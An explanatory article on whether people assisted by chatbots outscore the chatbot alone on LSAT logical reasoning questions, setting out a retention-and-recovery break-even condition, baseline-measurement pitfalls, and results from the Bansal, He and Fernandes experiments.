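# Do people working with a chatbot outperform the chatbot alone on logical reasoning tests?

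## What synergy means and how it is tested against the chatbot alone

Researchers use the term human–AI synergy when a person and an AI system working together do better on a task than the AI system does alone. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have made synergy easy to look for, because anyone can paste in a question, read the reply and then decide what to answer. Logical reasoning tests have made it easy to measure, because each question has one right answer and the score is the number of correct answers. On these tests, people with a chatbot usually score higher than people without one. It is harder to determine whether they also outscore the chatbot, and a surprising number of experiments cannot answer this question because nobody tested the chatbot alone.

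Much of the evidence comes from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which law schools in the United States use to choose among applicants. Each of its Logical Reasoning questions presents an argument a few sentences long and asks the candidate, for example, to find the assumption it rests on or the fact that would most weaken it. The candidate picks one of five answers. The questions require common-sense reasoning, such as noticing how two claims connect or conflict, but no knowledge of law or any other specialist subject. For this reason, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave LSAT questions, cut down to four answers each, to online crowd workers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*

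A question in the same style might run like this.

> A library stopped charging fines for late books in March. In the six months since then, borrowers have brought back more overdue books than in any earlier six-month period. Clearly, dropping the fines has made people more willing to return late books.
>
> Which one of the following, if true, most weakens the argument?
>
> (A) The fines had brought the library little money.
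> (B) In March the library also began to send weekly text messages to borrowers with overdue books.
> (C) Some borrowers still have not returned books that were due before March.
> (D) Before March, borrowers who owed large fines often stayed away from the library.
> (E) Several other libraries in the region still charge fines for late books.

The argument's last sentence concludes that dropping the fines *caused* people to return more late books. The only evidence is that returns went up *after* the fines were dropped, which doesn't prove that dropping them was the cause. An answer that weakens the argument will most likely offer another cause for the increase.

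(B) is the answer. If weekly reminders began in the same month, they could account for the whole rise, with the fines playing no part. (A) concerns the library's budget, which has no bearing on why people returned books. (C) is compatible with the conclusion, which is that people became more willing to return books, not that they returned every one. (E) would matter only if it came with return figures from those other libraries. (D) is tempting because it concerns the right people and sounds like an objection, but it helps the argument by explaining how fines could have kept books away.

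When a person answers this question with a chatbot's help, the pair scores the same as the chatbot alone if the person accepts its answer, whether that is (B) or (D). If the chatbot picks (B) but the person prefers (D) and overrules it, the pair loses a point that the chatbot alone would have earned. If the chatbot picks (D) but the person notices the text messages and changes the answer to (B), the pair gains a point. Synergy means that the gains outnumber the losses over the whole test.

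### What the pair has to beat

There are three scores to compare: what people get alone, what people get with the AI (the pair's score), and what the AI gets alone on the same questions (the *solo baseline*). Researchers use different terms depending on which of the other scores the pair has to beat.

- *Augmentation*: the pair scores higher than the person alone, whether or not it beats the AI.
- *Synergy*: the pair scores higher than the AI alone.
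- *Strong synergy*, also called complementary performance: the pair scores higher than the AI alone and higher than the person alone.

Augmentation without synergy is common. All eight earlier results that Bansal and colleagues collected show this pattern. In one, crowd workers had to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 51.1 percent alone and 74.6 percent with an AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0 percent. The AI's help raised the workers' score by more than 23 points, but they remained more than 12 points below the AI alone.

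A pair shows synergy when it outscores the AI alone, and strong synergy when it outscores both the AI alone and the person alone. The two results can differ only when people are better than the AI. If people alone score 80, the AI 70 and the pair 75, the pair shows synergy but not strong synergy, because people would have done better without the AI. If the AI scores 70 and people alone score 50, any pair that scores above 70 shows both. Recent chatbots usually outscore the average participant on LSAT questions, so for most purposes it is enough to compare the pair with the AI alone.

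That holds for averages, but an individual can beat the chatbot and still lose points by using it. For example, someone who would have scored 18 out of 20 alone might score 16 with help from a chatbot that scores 14. An experiment that has some people work with the AI and others work without it will miss this, because it doesn't measure what the people who used the AI would have scored alone.

Most people assume that a person working with an AI should outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, since otherwise one would just use the better of the two. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives this as the practical reason for testing the combination against the AI, but also describes when it is enough to beat the person alone. Law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, leaving only the choice between a person with the AI and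 a person without it. A few rare but very serious errors can also matter more than the average score, so a person who catches them may be worth including even if overall accuracy falls somewhat.

Researchers define synergy differently, which causes confusion. Vaccaro and colleagues reserve "human-AI synergy" for strong synergy, and call it "AI augmentation" when a pair beats the AI alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, likewise require the pair to beat either party working alone. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, an LSAT study with ChatGPT, ask only whether the pair beats the AI. On a test where the AI outscores the human, these definitions lead to the same result, because a pair that beats the AI also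 beats the human.

Some papers use "synergy" in senses further from outperforming the chatbot alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) reports under the label "Significant Synergy" that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. These are gains over unaided people, or augmentation, and they don't show whether anyone beat the model. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula in which the pair's performance equals the person's plus the AI's plus an extra term for productive interaction, so synergy means exceeding the *sum* of the two. This can't be taken literally on a test with a maximum score, because a person at 50 percent and an AI at 70 percent already add up to 120. The paper offers the formula as an idealization and uses comparisons with the standalone scores for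 measurement.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call synergy an umbrella term for several different ideas and propose replacing them with one from information theory. They split what the person and the AI together reveal about an outcome into four parts: what only the person supplies, what only the AI supplies, what both supply redundantly, and synergy, which appears only when the two are taken jointly. They reasonably object that the usual comparison, people with AI against people without, cannot distinguish synergy from substitution, where the person copies the AI's answer. But their standard also doesn't settle whether the pair outperforms the AI alone, because a pair could produce new information on the questions the AI misses, throw away correct answers elsewhere, and score below the AI.

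### Rescued answers and spoiled answers

To find what a person and the AI must do together to beat the AI alone, we can split the questions into those the AI gets right on its own and those it gets wrong, then measure the pair's accuracy on each group. The first group's share of all questions is the AI's solo accuracy, *a*.

On the pile the AI gets right, the pair also gets some share right. Call that share the *retention rate*, *g*. On the pile the AI gets wrong, the pair gets some share right anyway. That is the *recovery rate*, *r*. Every correct answer from the pair lies in one pile or the other, so the pair's accuracy *T* is

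T = a·g + (1 − a)·r

This is an identity. It assumes nothing about how people think or how chatbots work, and it holds for any pair on any test. To see whether the pair beats the AI, subtract *a* from both sides:

T − a = (1 − a)·r − a·(1 − g)

The first term on the right is the share of all questions on which the person rescues an AI error. The second is the share on which the person spoils a correct AI answer. The pair comes out ahead only if

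(1 − a)·r > a·(1 − g)

which is the *break-even condition*: rescued answers must outnumber spoiled ones.

In an invented example, an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A person working with it keeps 66 of those 70 correct answers and changes 4 to wrong ones, a retention rate of about 94 percent. The person also corrects 6 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 20 percent. The pair scores 66 + 6 = 72, two more than the AI alone, even though the person left four-fifths of the AI's errors uncorrected. The margin is thin, because changing three more correct answers to wrong ones would have put the pair at 69.

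The margin shrinks as the AI improves. The table holds the recovery rate at 20 percent and varies only the AI's solo score.

| AI's solo score out of 100 | Errors left to rescue | Errors rescued at a 20% recovery rate | Most correct answers the person can spoil and still finish ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 9 |
| 70 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 95 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The break-even condition is equivalent to r/(1 − g) > a/(1 − a), so the recovery rate has to be more than the spoiling rate multiplied by the AI's odds of being right. Those odds are about 2.3 at 70 percent accuracy and 9 at 90 percent. The table probably favors the human-AI team by holding the recovery rate fixed, since the errors that remain when an AI improves may well be on questions that people also find hard.

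A person who accepts every answer the AI gives has a retention rate of 100 percent and a recovery rate of zero, so the formula gives *T* = *a* and the pair ties with the AI. *Overreliance*, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, therefore never makes a pair score lower than the AI, but it does remove the chance of scoring higher. A person who ignores the AI gets their own unaided score.

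Another person may sense that the AI must be wrong sometimes and occasionally overrule it at random. Suppose they do so on a tenth of the questions and pick one of the other four answers blindly. They replace a tenth of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones but fix only a fortieth of its errors, because a blind pick among four is right a quarter of the time. If the AI scores 70 percent, they lose 7 percentage points and gain back only 0.75. On five-answer questions, random overruling leads to a lower score than the AI's alone whenever the AI does better than chance. To beat the AI, a person has to overrule it mostly on questions it got wrong, and on a multiple-choice test they also have to pick the right replacement.

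*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the break-even condition more formally. For each case, it records whether the person's first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision were each right. It proves that strong synergy is equivalent to a pair of inequalities on the frequencies of the eight possible patterns. One of these inequalities means that the cases where the final decision corrects an AI error outnumber those where it overturns a correct AI answer.

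They also publish counts from seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's output and then made a final decision. From these counts we can calculate retention and recovery in real data. In one study, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI, which was right in 1,242 of 1,548 recorded cases. The radiologists corrected 203 of its 306 errors, a recovery rate of 66 percent, but decided wrongly in 249 cases that it had got right. Their final decisions were 77 percent accurate, compared with 80 percent for the AI alone. In another study, orthopedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. They corrected 55 of the AI's 64 errors and decided wrongly in 25 of the 224 cases that it had got right. Their final decisions were 88 percent accurate, compared with 78 percent for the AI alone.

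Those recovery rates are far higher than the 20 percent in the invented example, partly because each diagnosis in these data is a yes or a no, so anyone who overrules a wrong AI is automatically right. An LSAT candidate who rightly distrusts the chatbot's (D) still has to choose among four other answers. The radiology counts are also relevant to the LSAT because almost all the rescues came from people sticking to what they already knew. In 202 of the 203 rescues, the radiologist had given the right diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

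### Running the chatbot alone

The AI's solo accuracy, *a*, appears on both sides of the break-even condition, so an experimenter who gets it wrong can reach the wrong verdict even if they handled the participants carefully. Many experimenters never measure it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons of people with and without generative AI, and only 171 included a score for the AI alone. The other nine-tenths can only be used to test for augmentation. *ChatBench*, a data set built from exam questions, uses the full design, with answers from the AI alone, users alone, and users with the AI on the same 396 questions.

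In a sound test of the chatbot alone, the AI answers the same questions as the participants, because LSAT questions vary in difficulty and a published score on a different set is a poor guide to performance on this one. The test also uses the same version of the model that the participants used, since companies update the models they offer under a single product name. Fernandes and colleagues, for instance, identify theirs as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, a dated snapshot. The experimenters state their prompt, run the model many times and average the scores. Fernandes and colleagues ran theirs 100 times on their twenty LSAT problems and got a mean score of 13.65.

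Each of these choices can tilt the result, sometimes by more than the effect under study.

A chatbot's replies normally involve some randomness, so it can answer (B) to a question on one run and (D) on the next. If it had the same 68 percent chance on each of the twenty questions and answered each one independently, its scores would vary around 13.65 with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so 12 and 15 would both be ordinary scores. That spread is an upper limit, and the true one is probably smaller, because a model tends to get some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Even so, a pair that averages 14 could beat the chatbot or lose to it depending on which single run the experimenters recorded.

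When results are averaged over runs, the AI may get a question right six times in ten. The identity still holds if that question counts as six-tenths right and four-tenths wrong. The AI's solo answers need to be kept separate from the advice people actually saw. In a free conversation, the chatbot may give an answer that it would seldom give alone, perhaps because the participant asked a leading question. Retention and recovery measured against the advice on the screen show how well people handled that advice, but beating that advice is not the same as beating the solo baseline.

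The prompt used for the baseline also affects the comparison. Suppose the experimenters ask the chatbot alone for just a letter, while participants ask it to explain its answer. If the model does better when it reasons at length, the pair will beat the baseline even if every participant simply copies the final answer. That gain comes from the prompt, and the chatbot could have achieved it without a person. Conversely, a long, carefully tuned prompt gives the chatbot alone an advantage that ordinary users never had. A baseline that matches what participants do is probably the fairest starting point. For Fernandes and colleagues, that would be the bare question, because their interface had a button for copying the problem and its answer choices into the chat, and they set aside roughly three-quarters of the 11,944 logged prompts as copies of the question. An experimenter who wants to know whether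 people are worth including at all would also need a second baseline with the best prompt available.

Instead of averaging the scores of many runs, one can score the chatbot's most frequent answer to each question. Suppose a test has twenty questions, and the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time on fifteen of them but only 20 percent of the time on the other five, where it usually gives the same wrong answer. Its average score is 12 + 1 = 13. Its most frequent answer is right on all fifteen easier questions and wrong on the other five, so by vote it scores 15. A person working with the chatbot who scores 14 would beat its average but not its vote. The right method depends on the alternative one has in mind. The average describes what a user can expect from asking once. A vote takes many runs but still involves no person. People working with the chatbot can also take a vote, by asking it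 the same question several times and using the most common answer.

The choice of questions may have the largest effect. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the AI would be about as accurate as people. They took twenty LSAT questions from a preparation book, and their model, a language model from the generation before chatbots, got 65 percent of them right, against 67 percent for unaided people in a pilot. When one party is far ahead, the other has little to contribute, and it is hard to do better than blindly following the AI. When the two are level, there is a real incentive to combine them, and a method of collaboration that fails even then is unlikely to succeed under worse conditions. An AI at 65 percent leaves 35 errors in every hundred to rescue, so the recovery rate has to be only about 1.9 times the spoiling rate to break even. A positive result under these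 conditions therefore shows that synergy can occur between equals, but not what would happen on a full LSAT with whatever AI people have to hand.

Selecting questions by whether a chatbot answered them correctly creates an extra problem, because its answers vary between runs. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly. An experimenter runs it once on 100 questions, keeps the 30 it missed and 30 it got right, and reports a solo accuracy of 50 percent on those 60. The errors were partly bad luck, so on a second run the model would get about 21 of the 30 missed questions right and about 9 of the other 30 wrong, for a total of about 42 correct, or 70 percent. A pair would therefore appear to beat the AI by about 12 questions just by asking it again. Experimenters can avoid this by measuring the baseline on fresh runs after choosing the questions.

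A model's training data may also include old test questions and their answers. If it does, the AI can score higher alone, and people have fewer errors to catch. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their LSAT problems. Bansal and colleagues checked that theirs were not easy to find online and were not in their model's training data.

The pair's score also depends on the experiment's design. Berger and colleagues argue that the choice of task, the timing and format of the advice, the incentives and the feedback all affect whether an experiment finds synergy. In their review of 74 earlier studies, the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. People who never learn when they were right to overrule the AI have little basis for deciding when to do it again. A failure to beat the AI under those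 conditions tells us about newcomers to the task, and practiced users might do better.

### How large a gap, and how certain

Researchers usually convert the gap in scores into an *effect size*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, because a one-point gap means different things on a twenty-question test and a hundred-question test. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the first experiment of Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people working with ChatGPT averaged 12.98 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 2.88, against 13.65 for the chatbot alone. The effect size is (12.98 − 13.65)/2.88, or −0.23, and the minus sign means that people with the chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone.

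This version is known as Cohen's *d*. A related measure, Hedges' *g*, corrects for the tendency of *d* to come out too large in small samples. (It is unrelated to the retention rate, which is also written *g*.) Vaccaro and colleagues follow the usual convention of treating values around 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Since the measure has no units, researchers can pool results from tests with quite different scoring, and the averages over hundreds of experiments use it.

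An effect size is hard to interpret until it is converted back into test questions. Here, −0.23 corresponds to a gap of 0.67 questions, or a little over three percentage points. The effect size also depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the scores had been half as spread out, the same gap would have produced an effect size of −0.47.

Whether a gap this small could be due to chance depends partly on whether the AI's average is treated as a fixed number. Fernandes and colleagues treat it as fixed, comparing the participants' average with 13.65 as though that figure were known exactly. The only uncertainty is then in the participants' average, and it equals 2.88 divided by the square root of 246, or about 0.18 points. The gap is roughly 3.7 times that, far above the factor of about 2 that researchers conventionally require.

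The AI's average of 13.65 is also uncertain, because it comes from 100 runs. The scatter of single runs is at most 2.1 points, so the uncertainty in their average is at most about 0.21. Combining this with the uncertainty in the people's average gives about 0.28, and the gap is 2.4 times that. The result still holds, but by a smaller margin. A gap of 0.45 would have passed the test if the AI's average were treated as exact, but could have failed once its uncertainty was included. If the baseline had been a single run, its uncertainty could have been as large as 2 points, which is too large to establish a gap of 0.67 no matter how many people took part.

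Recruiting more people or adding more runs does not make up for the small number of questions. The twenty problems are also a sample, and a different twenty might have suited people or the chatbot better. Pooling studies does not fix this, because Vaccaro and colleagues weight results by how much participants vary, regardless of whether a study used 15 test items or 500.

The fixed average also complicates any count of individual winners. Fernandes and colleagues report that 136 of the 246 participants, or 55 percent, did better than ChatGPT, even though the participants' average was lower. This is possible because a minority of very low scores can pull an average down. But anyone with 14 points counts as having beaten ChatGPT's average of 13.65, and some of ChatGPT's own solo runs must have beaten it too, because whole-number scores can average 13.65 only if some are 14 or higher. Showing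 that particular people outdo the chatbot would require comparing the share of people who reach each score with the share of solo runs that do.

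## A 2021 LSAT experiment with an AI as accurate as its users

The first LSAT test of whether people can outperform the AI they work with came before ChatGPT. Bansal and colleagues posted their paper in 2020 and presented it at a computing conference in May 2021. Their AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained further to pick one of four answers to a logical reasoning question. Crowd workers saw the model's pick and a number for its confidence in that pick. It was not a chatbot, so they couldn't ask it anything or have it try again.

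The experiment therefore can't show what conversation adds, but it tests synergy unusually cleanly. A classifier like this one always gives the same answer to the same question, so its solo score of 13 out of 20 doesn't vary between runs as a chatbot's does.

### Why the researchers wanted an even match

Many researchers had argued that an AI should explain its recommendations, and several had found that people made better decisions when it did. But in all eight results that Bansal and colleagues collected, the AI alone did better than people using it. In one, people classified others by income. They were right 65 percent of the time alone and 73 percent with the AI, which was right 75 percent of the time by itself. In another, people estimated house prices. Their average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model's average error alone was $200,000.

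Results like these are weak evidence that explanations help people judge advice. When an AI is far more accurate than people, as in the study of fake hotel reviews, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores. An explanation could do that without helping them spot the AI's errors.

So the researchers looked for tasks on which people would gain little by copying the AI. Besides the LSAT questions, they used beer and book reviews, which workers labeled as positive or negative. For each of these two tasks, they chose 50 reviews on which the AI was 84 percent accurate, close to people's accuracy in a pilot.

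### Twenty questions with an adviser called Marvin

For the LSAT task, RoBERTa was trained on ReClor, a public collection of logical reasoning questions from the LSAT and similar exams. RoBERTa scored 65 percent on the twenty questions from the preparation book, compared with 67 percent for unaided people in the pilot.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each two screening questions. Only 35 percent answered both correctly and finished the test. A random guesser would have passed the screening one time in sixteen. The paper reports 508 participants. This must be the number who got through, since it matches five groups of about 100, while 35 percent of 508 would be only 178 people. If so, roughly 1,450 people tried. Those who remained were probably better at this kind of question than the average crowd worker,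 or at least more willing to make an effort.

The workers also had a financial incentive to do well. They earned 30 cents for each correct answer on top of 75 cents in fixed pay, plus a bonus of $1, $2 or $3 for getting 30, 50 or 85 percent right. Unlike in most experiments of this kind, they learned after each question whether they had got it right, so they could work out over the test how far to trust the AI, which the interface called Marvin.

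One group worked alone. The other four saw Marvin's recommendation in a panel to the right of the question, a position the researchers chose to discourage blind copying. What else they saw depended on the group:

- *Confidence only*: the recommended answer and the model's confidence in it.
- *One answer explained*: the same, plus a short argument for the recommended answer.
- *Two answers explained*: arguments for the model's top two answers.
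- *Adaptive*: one argument when the model's confidence was high, two when it was low.

The confidence figures were a little misleading because the interface rescaled them so that the top two answers added up to 100 percent. If the model gave (B) a probability of 45 percent and (D) 15 percent, the worker would have seen 75 percent for (B).

The researchers wrote the explanations by hand because they had found no automatic method that could produce reasonable ones. For correct answers, one researcher condensed the preparation book's explanation to at most two sentences. The book didn't argue for wrong answers, so the researchers wrote those arguments themselves, in the same tone and at the same length. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reused these explanations next to answers from ChatGPT-5.

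So whenever Marvin recommended a wrong answer, workers in the explanation groups read a case for it written by someone who knew it was wrong and was trying to make it sound right. For the library question in the previous section, a case for the wrong answer (D) might be: "If people with large fines stayed away before March, the earlier figures were unusually low, so the increase is less impressive than it looks." This sounds sensible, and a reader has to stop and think to see that fines keeping people away is exactly what the argument in the question needs.

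### Every assisted group beat the AI

All four assisted groups scored higher than both the AI alone and the unaided group, which is strong synergy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the LSAT data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and confirmed the result for every group.

Their margin over the AI is harder to determine. Bansal and colleagues report that workers who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence did 20.1 percent better, in relative terms, than unaided workers. If the unaided group scored 67 percent, as people did in the pilot, the assisted group scored about 80 percent, 15 points more than the AI.

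The payments suggest that this is too high. A worker with 16 correct answers out of 20 would have earned $7.55, and one who copied all of Marvin's answers would have earned $6.65. The average payment was $6.30. That average includes the unaided workers, who earned less, but it still fits assisted scores slightly above 65 percent much better than scores around 80. The unaided group probably did worse than the pilot group, perhaps scoring between 55 and 60 percent. It can't have scored below 54 percent, or a 20.1 percent gain wouldn't have lifted the assisted group past the AI. Unaided scores on the beer reviews showed a similar drop, from 87 percent in the pilot to 82 percent in the main experiment.

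If that is right, the workers and the AI were less evenly matched than the researchers had planned, and the workers' margin over the AI was modest. A worker who scored 70 percent, for example, would have got one more question right than Marvin, having corrected one more of its answers than they made wrong.

### Why the explanations didn't help

None of the explanations improved on showing the confidence figure alone. The differences between the LSAT groups were small enough to be due to chance, with p-values between 0.64 and 0.87 (researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). But with about 100 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. If scores varied as much as they did among the ChatGPT users in Fernandes and colleagues' study, only a difference of about four percentage points or more would have been statistically significant.

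When workers saw an argument for the AI's recommended answer, they were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. They therefore did better on the questions the AI got right (a higher retention rate) and worse on the ones it got wrong (a lower recovery rate), and the overall score hardly changed.

How those two effects balance depends on the AI's accuracy. At 65 percent, each extra point of retention adds 0.65 points to the pair's score, and each lost point of recovery takes away 0.35. They cancel out if recovery falls nearly twice as far as retention rises. With an AI that is right 87 percent of the time, recovery would have to fall almost seven times as far. The same persuasive explanation can therefore raise the pair's score with a strong AI but not with one that is only as accurate as its users. Even with the strong AI, persuasion alone can only bring the pair's score up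 toward the AI's.

Workers still liked the explanations. Between 63 and 66 percent of those who saw two arguments, either always or only when Marvin's confidence was low, rated its help as useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only the confidence figure. But when asked how they had used Marvin, only 2 percent of the LSAT workers described using the explanations to check its reasoning, and checking an argument about an LSAT question is nearly as much work as answering the question.

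Guo and colleagues tested whether people trusted the AI too much by separating how *often* people follow an AI from *when* they follow it. They compared the workers' scores with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing, on each question, between a person's own answer and the AI's. Then they calculated what the same decision-maker would score if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the workers did. Any drop between those two scores is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest of the gap, down to the workers' actual scores, is the loss from following it on the wrong questions.

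Suppose a worker and the AI disagree on ten questions, and the AI is right on six of them and the worker on four. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the six it has right and gets all ten right. A real worker might follow the AI just as often, but on four questions where it is right and two where it is wrong, and would then get only six right.

The LSAT workers mostly had this problem. They followed the AI somewhat more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but nearly all of their shortfall from that ideal came from following it on the wrong questions. They gained only a small part of what combining their judgment with the AI's could have offered. The ideal is demanding because, in the main analysis, it amounts to knowing in hindsight who was right, which no worker could know. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious version of the ideal and reached the same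 conclusions. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes would probably have helped these workers little, because they needed some sign of which answers were wrong.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people in ten other data sets, including the beer and book reviews from this experiment, also had trouble telling good AI advice from bad. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, people switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time. Unlike the LSAT workers, they followed the AI too little on average.

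### What the even match made possible

Two equally accurate partners can beat either one alone only if they make different mistakes. If Marvin and a worker missed the same seven questions, neither discussion nor good judgment about whom to trust would help. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by looking at how unaided workers did on each question. On the LSAT, most people could answer some of the questions the AI missed, and the AI correctly answered many of the questions people found hard. People and the AI made more of the same mistakes on the book reviews, where the AI's advice raised people's scores by only 2.2 percent.

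The table shows the expected results for 100 questions if people are right 67 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Assuming unrelated errors is probably optimistic, since some questions are hard for everyone.

| Who is right | AI at 65 percent | AI at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 64 |
| Only the AI | 21 | 31 |
| Only the person | 23 | 3 |
| Neither | 12 | 2 |

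With the 65 percent AI, exactly one of the two is right on 44 questions, and each is right on about half of those. A person who picks the right answer on 60 percent of them ends up with about 70 correct answers overall, more than either gets alone. This doesn't take much skill, since it might be enough to have a confidence figure that is only loosely related to the truth, or a sense of which questions one found easy.

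With the 95 percent accurate AI, the person is right in only about 3 of 34 such disagreements. To match the AI's score, they would have to pick the right side about 90 percent of the time, which they could do by simply following the AI. The workers in this experiment never used an AI that was so much more accurate than they were. Bansal and colleagues point out that a team could still outperform the AI alone in that situation if the weaker member makes different errors.

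People and an AI with similar accuracy don't necessarily do much better together, either. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the AI was 60 percent accurate and unaided people were 61.9 percent accurate. Two groups that researchers had expected to do especially well with the AI scored 61 and 61.9 percent, slightly better than the AI but no better than people working alone. When the AI was wrong, its advice made people less accurate than they would have been without it.

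### A similar test in which people lost to the AI

Bansal and colleagues worried that showing the recommendation from the start had made it hard for people to think for themselves, and they suggested asking for a first answer before revealing it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) did this with 249 participants and questions from ReClor, the dataset RoBERTa was trained on. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.

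The AI's advice was right on eight of the twelve scored questions, or 66.7 percent, because the researchers chose in advance which questions it would get right. Participants averaged 56.9 percent with its help, so they would have scored almost ten percentage points higher by copying all its answers. They answered correctly on at most 85 percent of the questions the AI got right, and that figure assumes they corrected none of its errors. For each error they did correct, they must have missed one more question that the AI got right.

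The immediate cause was that people switched to the AI's answer only 45 percent of the time when it differed from their own. Highlighting the phrases that had most influenced a language model trained on these questions made no clear difference.

He and colleagues attribute much of the stubbornness to overconfidence. After the first six questions, they asked participants how many they had got right. Those who guessed too high had scored 45 percent with the AI's help, those who guessed correctly 61 percent, and those who guessed too low 72 percent. The last group seems to have beaten the AI, but this is weak evidence of synergy, because people who got lucky were more likely to have scored above their own guess and so to end up in that group. Some people in this group then took a short tutorial that showed them their mistakes, and their average fell from 73 to 55 percent on the next six questions.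 He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have left them feeling superior to the AI. A return to ordinary luck would also explain at least part of the fall.

The two experiments used similar questions and AIs that were right about two-thirds of the time, but their results fell on opposite sides of the break-even condition. One likely reason is that participants in the later study were weaker relative to the AI. Their final answers agreed with its advice 66.5 percent of the time, which implies that their first answers had agreed with it on only about 39 percent of questions. People who were right two-thirds of the time would have agreed with it more often. Participants in the later study had to pass attention checks but not a reasoning test, whereas two-thirds of the people who tried the earlier experiment failed its screening questions. They also got no feedback on the twelve scored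 questions, so they had less chance to learn that the AI was more accurate than they were.

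## Two experiments with ChatGPT-4o on twenty LSAT problems

The AIs in the earlier LSAT experiments gave one fixed recommendation per question. A chatbot also explains its answers, responds to follow-up questions, and may change its answer if the user objects, any of which might help people catch its mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues ran two experiments in which people worked through twenty LSAT problems with ChatGPT. They posted a preprint in September 2024 and published the paper in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

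GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 out of 20, which left people about six mistakes per test to correct. Later models answer nearly every LSAT question correctly.

### How the experiments worked

Participants saw a problem with a copy button on one side of the screen and a chat window on the other. For each problem, they had to send ChatGPT at least one message before choosing an answer. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many of the twenty problems they had got right.

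Since everyone had to consult ChatGPT first, the experiments didn't record what each person would have answered alone, so the first experiment used an older study for that comparison. The problems come from the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who used them to study how well people judge their own performance. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated that work on a much larger scale in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021). They gave online workers the closest version of the original problems that Kruger and Dunning could supply, and the workers answered without AI. The 3,543 participants who passed the attention checks and took at least five minutes scored 9.45 on average.

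In the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own unaided group. They also offered participants a bonus of 50 pence for accurately estimating their own scores, to see whether the money would make people monitor themselves better. Everyone received the bonus in the end. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they offered nothing extra for correct answers.

### The scores

| Group | People | Average out of 20 | Standard deviation |
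|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone, 100 runs | none | 13.65 | not given |
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 2.88 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 2.44 |
| Second experiment, unaided | 207 | 9.71 | 3.59 |
| Jansen and colleagues, unaided | 3,543 | 9.45 | 3.59 |

People who used ChatGPT got about three and a half more questions right than people who didn't, a large augmentation effect (effect size about 1.2 in both experiments). But they did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, with effect sizes of −0.23 and −0.14, so on average there was no synergy.

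In the first experiment, users changed more of ChatGPT's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, by an average of 0.67 answers per person. The averages don't show how many changes of each kind they made. If users never corrected an error, they kept 95 percent of the answers ChatGPT would have got right alone. If they corrected one error in six, they must have changed about one in eight correct answers to wrong ones.

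The second experiment is weaker evidence that people did worse than ChatGPT. The gap was 0.34 questions, about 2.2 times the uncertainty in the participants' average (p = 0.031). Including the uncertainty in ChatGPT's own average could lower that ratio to 1.3. Across both experiments, users averaged 13.14, half a question below ChatGPT, and this gap is about 2.1 times the uncertainty even on the most cautious assumption. Users like these probably do no better on average than GPT-4o alone on these twenty problems, and may well do slightly worse.

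The benefit over unaided people may be larger than the table suggests. Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each group in the second experiment but kept 245 of those with ChatGPT and only 207 of those without. Of the 48 people they excluded across both groups, 42 had finished too quickly. A careless person can click through the test in a few minutes without ChatGPT, but has to wait for twenty replies when using it and so may not be excluded. Excluding careless people mostly from the unaided group would have raised that group's average.

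The second experiment also took longer for people with ChatGPT, about 52 minutes compared with 25 minutes for people without it, partly because only the ChatGPT group filled in a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI. Despite the time they spent, ChatGPT users scored slightly lower on the test than they would have by copying its answers.

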